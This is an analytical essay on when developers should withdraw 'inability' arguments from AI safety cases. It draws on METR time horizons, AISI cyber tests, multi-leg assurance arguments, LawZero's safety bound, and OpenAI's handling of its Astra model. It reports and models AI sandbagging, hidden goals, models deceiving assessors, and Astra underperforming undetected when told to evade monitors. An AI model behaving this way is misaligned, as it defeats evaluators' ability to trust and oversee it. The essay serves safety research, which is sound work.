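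Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR's tasks are exhausted only at a 50% success rate, with plenty of room left at 80% and more at 95%. This is a good point about whether people can rely on these models for work, but it is much less reassuring about harm, because an attacker can often try again after failing. Suppose a model's time horizon is 12 hours at 50% and 2.4 hours at 80%. If the usual S-shaped curve through those two points continues, the model succeeds at about 10% of 160-hour tasks. The expiry formula therefore errs toward keeping a test result valid too long, because it sets expiry at the point where the model succeeds half the time.

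Harder tests would help, but they take time to build. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows 2.4-fold in that time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is the METR update that added longer tasks, and its full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

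### How past claims turned out

In early 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year", as quoted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that AI companies were implicitly relying on low benchmark scores to justify their releases, and that those benchmarks were saturating faster and faster. One test of laboratory knowledge came out in July 2024, and by September an OpenAI model scored 75% on its questions about correcting lab instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts.

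Taken literally, Shlegeris's prediction was too early. Google DeepMind published its inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, and METR relied largely on inability when it assessed GPT-5 that August. Neither argument had clearly failed by early 2026, but both had short time limits. Google DeepMind's case covered successor models for only about four months, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the GPT-5 work as an assessment of that model or "near-future models". METR added that extending the approach as models improved would take considerable work.

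The pace of progress over the following months shows the risk of extending a test result to successor models. By Lee's figures, time horizons rose from 3 hours for GPT-5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in six months. An evaluator using the seven-month doubling time in METR's original paper would have expected about 5.4 hours. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 barely includes that figure, so the forecast may have been closer than it looks. An inability claim with a large margin would still have held, but one due to expire after one more doubling would not.

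METR's confidence in the GPT-5 result depended on more than the scores. An AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist about whether the measurements could be misleading. With a predictor that returns only a number, evaluators would have no written reasoning to review, and so less reason to believe its low scores.

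Cyberattacks provide the clearest case of an inability claim becoming false. AISI built The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a small company network. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI system to complete it from start to finish. Two years earlier, according to AISI, the best models could barely do beginners' tasks. The network had no active defenders, and the simulation started with the attacker already inside. Even so, it was no longer true after that month's result that no AI system could carry out a long network attack unaided.

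According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy test, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, at a typical cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. An evaluator who tracked only the pass rate would have seen it go from zero to 100% between one model and the next.

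Barnett and Thiergart warn of a similar problem. Evaluators schedule their tests on the assumption that they will see warning signs in easier abilities before a dangerous one arrives. But the gap may be shorter than the interval between tests, or both abilities may arrive together. AISI did have some warning, since models had already completed its two easier attack simulations, but it still got the date wrong, even though it had built the test.

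Help Net Security lists several weaknesses in the Zero Energy result as evidence about real attacks: AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no human or AI team defended the network, one important Windows protection was off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Haigh advised British organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. That would include most safety cases that developers have built on inability.

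### A trial that does not carry over

Some inability claims rest on experiments with people rather than tests of models. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices to find out whether AI models from mid-2025 helped them with laboratory biology, and found no significant benefit. The trial is better evidence than a quiz because it measures what novices can do with an AI system's help.

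However, a trial can find "no significant benefit" even when AI helps. Suppose 10% of novices would succeed without AI and 20% with it. A trial that split 153 people evenly between the two conditions would miss this doubling more than half the time. AISI's own studies suggest that AI does help novices. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that, in December 2025, AISI said novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a language model's help. AISI also found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as the internet alone did. The studies measured different things, so both sets of results could be right.

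The trial is still good evidence about the models it tested, when used by people with similar experience and access. It can't support a claim about a model from late 2026. At a four-month doubling time, task lengths grow about 19-fold in 17 months. That rate comes from software tasks, and nobody has a comparable one for laboratory work, where progress may be much slower because the work requires manual skill and equipment as well as knowledge. Even so, a developer citing the trial for a newer model has to show that the newer model helps novices no more than the old ones did, which would take another trial.

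## When to withdraw the argument and what must replace it

Withdrawing the inability argument means no longer giving it any weight in a safety case, for one route to harm or for all of them. A predictor can cause an intended catastrophe of its own only if it has a goal that leads there and is able to reach it, so a developer can argue against either:

P(intended catastrophe) ≤ P(goal) × P(able | goal).

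Suppose a developer puts the chance of a hidden goal at 5%, and the chance that a predictor with such a goal could act on it at 2%. The risk is then at most 0.1%, the limit that Clymer and colleagues mention. If the developer withdraws the inability argument, it has to assume the second chance is 100%, and the risk could be as high as 5%. To get back to 0.1%, the developer needs a no-goals argument strong enough to put the chance of a hidden goal at 0.1%, one-fiftieth of the original estimate.

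Suppose the developer could train the same kind of predictor many times and reliably check each copy for hidden goals. About 60 clean copies would give 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of training runs leave a hidden goal. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean copies. Nobody trains a frontier model that many times or has a reliable check for hidden goals, so most of the extra support for the replacement argument would have to come from theory.

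### Why the two arguments can fail together

Multiplying the chance that a predictor has a hidden goal by the average chance that a predictor is able to pursue one gives the right answer only if predictors with hidden goals are no more able than the rest.

Suppose the developer is 90% sure that its predictor is weak. A weak predictor has a 1% chance of having a hidden goal and no chance of being able to cause a catastrophe. A strong one has a 41% chance of having a hidden goal and, whether or not it has one, a 20% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe. The averages are still 5% for the hidden goal and 2% for the ability. But the risk that the predictor has both is 0.1 × 0.41 × 0.2 = 0.82%, about eight times the 0.1% that multiplying the averages gives, because both dangers are concentrated in the strong predictor.

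Withdrawing the inability argument then also requires a stronger replacement. Only a strong predictor could have the ability, so a test that proves the ability also proves that the predictor is strong. This raises the chance of a hidden goal from 5% to 41%, so the no-goals argument has to reduce that chance by a factor of 410 instead of 50.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that accuracy and safety reinforce each other, so a more accurate predictor should be less likely to have a hidden goal. The table compares the possible relationships between goals and ability. In every row, the average chance of having a hidden goal is 5%, and the average chance of being able to pursue one is 2%.

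| Assumption | Chance of a goal if weak | Chance of a goal if strong | Risk while the argument stands | Risk once a test proves the ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong predictors have goals more often | 1% | 41% | 0.82% | 41% |
| Strength makes no difference | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Strong predictors have goals less often | 5.5% | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.5% |

The numbers are invented, but the choice between the rows matters a great deal. There is some reason to favour the top row for an ordinary system, because a network needs some ability before it can run an internal search toward a goal, and a more able network is better at hiding that goal from auditors. The bottom row depends on LawZero's training method working as intended, which nobody has yet shown at scale. A developer using another method would have little reason to assume the bottom row.

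### Two-legged arguments

Engineers in other industries have faced the same problem. A safety case sometimes contains two separate lines of argument, called legs, that each support the same claim. Regulators used such an argument to assess the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) examines how much confidence the second leg adds.

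In one of their examples, a leg gives 90% confidence in a claim if its assumptions are true, and there is a 10% chance that they are false. If a leg with false assumptions is cautiously treated as worthless, one leg gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% confidence. A second leg of the same quality raises this to 89.1% if there is a 1% chance that both sets of assumptions are false, to 85.5% if that chance is 5%, and not at all if the assumptions always fail together.

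Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that legs are ever fully independent. Engineers who learn that their tests didn't represent real use should also be less confident that they wrote down the system's requirements correctly, because they understand the system less well than they thought. Likewise, a team that finds its predictor had recognised the test questions all along should lose some confidence in its account of what training taught the predictor.

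Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, model an argument with two legs, one based on testing and the other on a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. In one example, each leg alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim. Together they leave 4.5%, which is still more than the 1.4% that multiplying the two doubts would have given.

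Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which favorable evidence lowers confidence. In one, an assessor goes from 99.6% to 66.8% confident that a system is safe enough after seeing it pass 17,921 tests without a failure. The clean record makes the assessor doubt whatever was judging the tests. Confidence in it falls from 99.4% to 53%, which lowers confidence in the system too. Littlewood and Wright searched for parameter values that would produce such results, and they take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs like these.

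For a predictor, I think the effect is quite likely.

Suppose a test includes ten easy items, each of which an honest predictor of this accuracy would pass half the time, and the team starts with a 5% probability that the predictor is holding back or the test is broken. If the predictor fails all ten, that probability should rise to 98%, because an honest predictor would fail all ten only once in 1,024 tries.

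### What LawZero's bound would have to carry

If the inability argument for a predictor is withdrawn, the most developed replacement is the safety theorem of Bengio and colleagues, which bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by C_bad × R_shell. If the rarity, R_shell, is at most one dangerous predictor in a trillion within any loss band, and the multiplier, C_bad, is a million, that chance is at most one in a million.

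Unlike an inability argument, this argument doesn't require the predictor to be weak, so it doesn't expire merely because predictors improve. It also doesn't depend on a test that the predictor could fail on purpose. But the theorem doesn't rule out a case where one predictor in a trillion is dangerous and the multiplier is a trillion, which would make the bound 100%.

The rarity is hard to measure because it concerns randomly initialised networks, almost all of which predict very badly. A team could draw billions of them without finding one as accurate as a trained predictor, so it can't just count how many of the accurate ones are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics to sample such rare cases. They also propose that red teams search for dangerous predictors within narrow bands. Such a search could refute the claim of rarity by finding many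 dangerous predictors, but it could not establish the claim by failing to find any.

The multiplier is the more worrying of the two quantities. Bengio and colleagues argue that it should be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. However, a network that plans internally might be unusually good at predicting people who plan. If training favours such networks for their accuracy, and they are more often dangerous, the dangerous share rises even though nobody rewarded harm. To check for this, Bengio and colleagues propose taking predictors with matching scores and testing whether quantities that steer training, such as gradients, can pick out a harmless stand-in for the dangerous group. If they can, the multiplier may be large.

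Setting a stricter limit on risk doesn't solve the problem, because it classes more predictors as dangerous, which makes dangerous predictors less rare and the bound weaker. A simpler result avoids the multiplier. If training brings the predictor close enough to the Bayesian posterior, and a guardrail using that posterior would be safe, then the deployed system is safe too. But real training stops short of that point, and nobody can say in advance how close the predictor must get.

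The theorem also covers less than the inability argument did. LawZero describes it as a case that rests on assumptions, not a guarantee. LawZero also excludes deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes and larger agents built on the predictor from what it covers.

| Source of harm | Does inability cover it? | Does the bound cover it? | What else could |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden goal | Yes | Yes, if its assumptions hold | Audits of training and behaviour, a separate monitor |
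| A malicious user | Yes | No | Limits on access, refusals, monitoring of accounts |
| An honest mistake | No, since weaker predictors make more of them | No | Accuracy checks, wide safety margins, a second opinion |
| An agent built around the predictor | Only if testers built one too | No | A separate safety case for the agent |

The second row is the biggest gap, because even a perfect no-goals argument leaves misuse open.

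### Six conditions for withdrawal

Before testing the model, a developer should decide what would require withdrawing the inability argument, because after a bad result it is easy to find reasons why the test was too harsh. Each condition below corresponds to a premise the argument needs, so any one of them should be enough to withdraw it.

| Withdraw when | Because this premise has failed | What could restore the argument |
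|---|---|---|
| The predictor passes a proxy task | It can't do something the harm requires | A different task that is also necessary, chosen before testing |
| The margin is smaller than the elicitation gap | Nobody could bring out enough extra ability | Better elicitation that still leaves a margin |
| The test saturates | The test shows an upper limit | Harder tasks that the predictor fails |
| Testers can't exclude deliberate underperformance | A low score reflects low ability | Evidence that testers can recover hidden ability |
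| Access widens | The test covered the real setting | A new test in the new setting |
| The developer retrains the model | The tested model is the one in use | A new test of the new weights |

When a predictor passes a proxy task, the developer loses a reason for thinking it safe and must withdraw the argument, even though the pass doesn't show that the predictor is dangerous. A predictor that can tell which of a hundred actions serve a harmful aim may still be unable to get its false estimates past an auditor. The developer can propose a different task, but must choose it before the result is known. Otherwise it could respond to every pass by claiming that the next task is the one that matters.

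To estimate the elicitation gap, the developer should use the largest improvement anyone has achieved on a comparable system, not the average. Suppose a predictor gets 30% of planted dangerous changes past auditors, and the danger level is 50%. If later work on similar predictors raised their scores by 5, 8 and 22 percentage points, the argument fails, because adding the largest improvement gives 52%, even though adding the average of about 12 points would give only 42%.

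The condition on underperformance needs a practical standard, since nobody can prove that a predictor is performing at its best. One option is a blind exercise in which a separate team secretly trains some copies of the predictor to hide an ability and mixes them with ordinary copies. The testers then try to bring the ability out. If they succeed with all of 30 altered copies, they can be 95% confident that they would miss no more than about 10% of such cases. Natural underperformance may be harder to undo than the planted kind, so passing this exercise is only a minimum requirement for relying on low scores.

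Access widens when the developer adds new tools, a new group of customers, a fine-tuning service or a log of past queries, or decides to let each answer settle more cases. Most of these changes are reversible, so the developer can suspend the argument, retest and perhaps restore it. If the weights are stolen, the loss can't be reversed, and the argument has to cover everything a thief could do with them for as long as anyone has a copy.

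Developers will like the retraining condition least, because they may update a model every week and a full set of tests each time would be impractical. A reasonable compromise is to run a short set of sensitive tests after small updates, such as tests of the component steps of a dangerous task, and the full set whenever those scores move by more than a limit fixed in advance. Some regulation already takes a similar approach. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, European Union rules require OpenAI to revise its model reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

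These conditions all depend on someone noticing a change. An expiry date covers unnoticed changes, such as a new prompting technique that circulates among attackers for months before testers hear of it. The argument should lapse on the date or the event, whichever comes first. Blockport reports that OpenAI must also reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. If abilities double every four months, they grow 2.8-fold in six months, so a claim about a line of models would need at least that much margin on the day of the test.

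### One route at a time

A developer can withdraw the inability argument one route at a time. For a broad predictor, the developer should usually withdraw it first for the guardrail route, which requires the same abilities the customer is paying for. The argument might hold longer for biased scientific explanations, which take more expertise and planning, and longer still for a predictor that outputs only a number.

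Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, gives a practical example of this, though for assistants, not predictors. It says Claude Opus 4.6 has a high level of knowledge about known chemical and biological weapons, and it relies on safeguards there, including software that screens conversations in real time. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, has lighter protections. Anthropic judges that Opus 4.6 can't yet give well-resourced groups significant help with new weapons, and the only safeguard it lists for these is continued monitoring of capabilities. So Anthropic no longer uses the inability argument for known weapons, but still relies on it almost entirely for new ones, even though the model is the same. It rates the risk from new weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty", which is less confident than its rating for any of the other three risks it assesses.

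Partial withdrawal has limited use, however, because being unable to cause a catastrophe in three ways does not stop a predictor from causing one in a fourth. The developer can still use the surviving claims to decide where to spend less on safeguards, but can no longer use them to argue that the system as a whole is safe.

A predictor that can hide its abilities in one test can probably hide them in others, so if evaluators can't rule out underperformance, the argument fails for every route that depends on low scores. If the predictor passes a proxy task, the argument fails only for the routes that relied on that task. Claims based on architecture still hold in both cases, as long as the architecture stays in place.

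### Who has to prove what

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as defensible arguments, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. A critic only has to show that one of the premises no longer has enough support, not that the predictor is dangerous.

The standard for an inability argument can be a probability. If it were certainty, a determined critic could always keep a system off the market, because nobody can prove a negative. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) separates how much confidence a decision requires from how much the argument provides. A developer can decide how much is required without looking at any test results.

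Suppose, hypothetically, that withdrawing the argument means adding safeguards that delay a release at a cost of $500 million. Without them, a predictor able to cause a catastrophe has a 1% chance of doing so, through a hidden goal or a malicious user, and the damage would be $1 trillion. The expected damage from such a predictor is $10 billion. If the safeguards work perfectly, the delay is worth it when the chance that the predictor is able to cause a catastrophe exceeds 5%. In this example, the developer should withdraw the argument once its confidence that the predictor is unable to cause one falls below 95%.

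Now suppose the company would bear only $10 billion of the damage, because any larger loss would bankrupt it. Its own expected loss from an able predictor is then $100 million, which is less than the cost of the delay. A company that considered only its own losses would keep the argument even if it knew the argument was false. This is the main reason not to leave the decision to the developer alone.

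### OpenAI's decision on Astra

The clearest public example of a developer giving up an inability argument comes from OpenAI in August 2026, although OpenAI doesn't describe it in those terms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for models with High dangerous capability, and during development as well for models at the Critical level. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a broad goal.

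On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. Although OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do these things, it restricted the model's network and tool access, began monitoring its reasoning in every agentic use, and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the stricter rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also planned to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. This puts the burden of proof where it belongs, because the restrictions began when OpenAI could no longer show that the model was incapable.

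The proof followed within a month. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, reports that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of exploiting known flaws. Because that benchmark was saturated and the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In other tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer running the browser. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical and released it two days later.

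The case for release therefore depended on other arguments. OpenAI considered separately the threat of people misusing the model and the threat of the model acting against its instructions. On misuse, it reports that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement but a weak replacement for inability. If ten different tricks each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would work 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers, account monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced functions, so the real chance could be far lower.

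OpenAI uses evidence about how Astra behaves to address the risk that the model itself will misbehave. In simulated tests with tempting but forbidden targets, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when instructed to evade its monitors, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra breaks rules less often than its predecessor. But a model that can conceal poor effort may also be able to conceal bad intentions, so the growth in ability that ended the inability argument also weakened part of the evidence that replaced it.

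Astra is an agent, and a predictor that outputs probabilities would need different safeguards, but the same order of events would apply. OpenAI had treated an earlier model as High in February, which gave it about six months to develop stronger protections before it had to announce that Critical was possible, a warning that a developer with a single threshold would not have had.

### Anthropic's narrower claim

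Anthropic's February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 retains a more modest inability argument. It rests its case on the model having no dangerous, consistent goals, rather than on the model being too weak to cause harm. It supports this with an assessment of the model's behaviour, and claims that the model is unable to undermine that assessment. The evidence it lists includes the model's unreliability on complex tasks, its awareness of being tested and its performance in tests of sabotage.

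This retreat is sensible because fooling a team of specialists who are looking for deception is probably harder than getting one bad change past a busy engineer, so the narrower claim should hold for longer. The inability it still relies on is also the most useful one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous goal, and that assessors catch such a goal 95% of the time if the model can't deceive them and 10% of the time if it can. Suppose also that they never raise a false alarm. A clean assessment then lowers the chance of a dangerous goal to about 0.3% if the model can't deceive the assessors, but only to about 4.5% if it can.

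| Chance that a model with a dangerous goal can deceive the assessors | Chance of a dangerous goal after a clean assessment |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 2.4% |
| 100% | 4.5% |

In the last row the assessment is almost worthless. So a developer that replaces an inability argument with a behavioural argument about goals still needs to show that the model is unable to do something, and that claim expires too. The same withdrawal conditions apply to it, especially the one about underperformance. LawZero's bound has an advantage because it is based on how training works, not on how the finished predictor behaves. But anyone testing the bound by searching for dangerous predictors would have to recognise them, and a capable one might be hard to recognise.

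The report was Anthropic's first under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic expects to publish such reports every three to six months. They cover its safeguards and its models' abilities, and include models it uses only internally. Regular reports with this scope fit the withdrawal conditions better than a single test at release.

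The report's weighing of benefits is harder to defend. Anthropic concludes that its continued development of AI is good for society on balance, partly because it keeps the company in a position to do useful things. Weighing benefits is reasonable, and delay has real drawbacks, but a company will always be inclined to place a high value on its own survival at the frontier. A developer should therefore settle whether the inability argument still holds before anyone considers the consequences of withdrawing it. If the argument no longer holds and the developer releases the system anyway, outsiders can then see that it knowingly accepted a risk.

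### Withdrawing too late or too early

Commercial pressure mostly encourages companies to withdraw the argument late. Few would openly keep a disproved argument, but they can more easily postpone the test that would disprove it, attribute a pass to contamination, or change the rule. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that developers may update their policies as they learn more about the risks. That is necessary in a young field, but it lets a company revise a threshold just as a model approaches it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August 2026 while deciding how to classify Astra. OpenAI was also tightening its security, so this isn't evidence that it wanted weaker rules. A simple safeguard would be to judge each model by the stricter of the rules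 in force when its training began and those in force at its release.

Withdrawing the argument early has drawbacks. OpenAI expects its safeguards for Astra to cause more friction than it ultimately intends, and says they may interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. A predictor that withholds too many answers could likewise delay a useful drug or leave a hospital without a warning. If each of the six conditions had a 5% chance of being triggered by mistake in a given quarter, and the mistakes were independent, a developer would withdraw the argument needlessly in about 26% of quarters. After a few false alarms, managers might stop taking the conditions seriously.

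Developers can also withdraw the inability argument too soon. For a very weak predictor, it is the best argument available. Replacing it with theorems whose key quantities nobody can measure would make the safety case less reliable, even though it would look more advanced.

Withdrawing the argument too late is harder to correct than withdrawing it too early. A developer who withdraws it too early can run better tests and reinstate it with some delay, but one who withdraws it too late may already have released the weights or sold access to millions of users. So when the evidence is evenly balanced, it seems right to withdraw the argument.

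Developers can make the choice between stopping and continuing less painful by starting on the replacement early. Suppose the inability argument for a line of predictors is calculated to expire in eight months, and adequate safeguards take six months to build and test. Work on them has to begin within two months, while every test still shows that the predictor is harmless. If the developer waits for a test to fail, it will have to either stop for half a year or continue without any safety argument, and competition will push it to continue.
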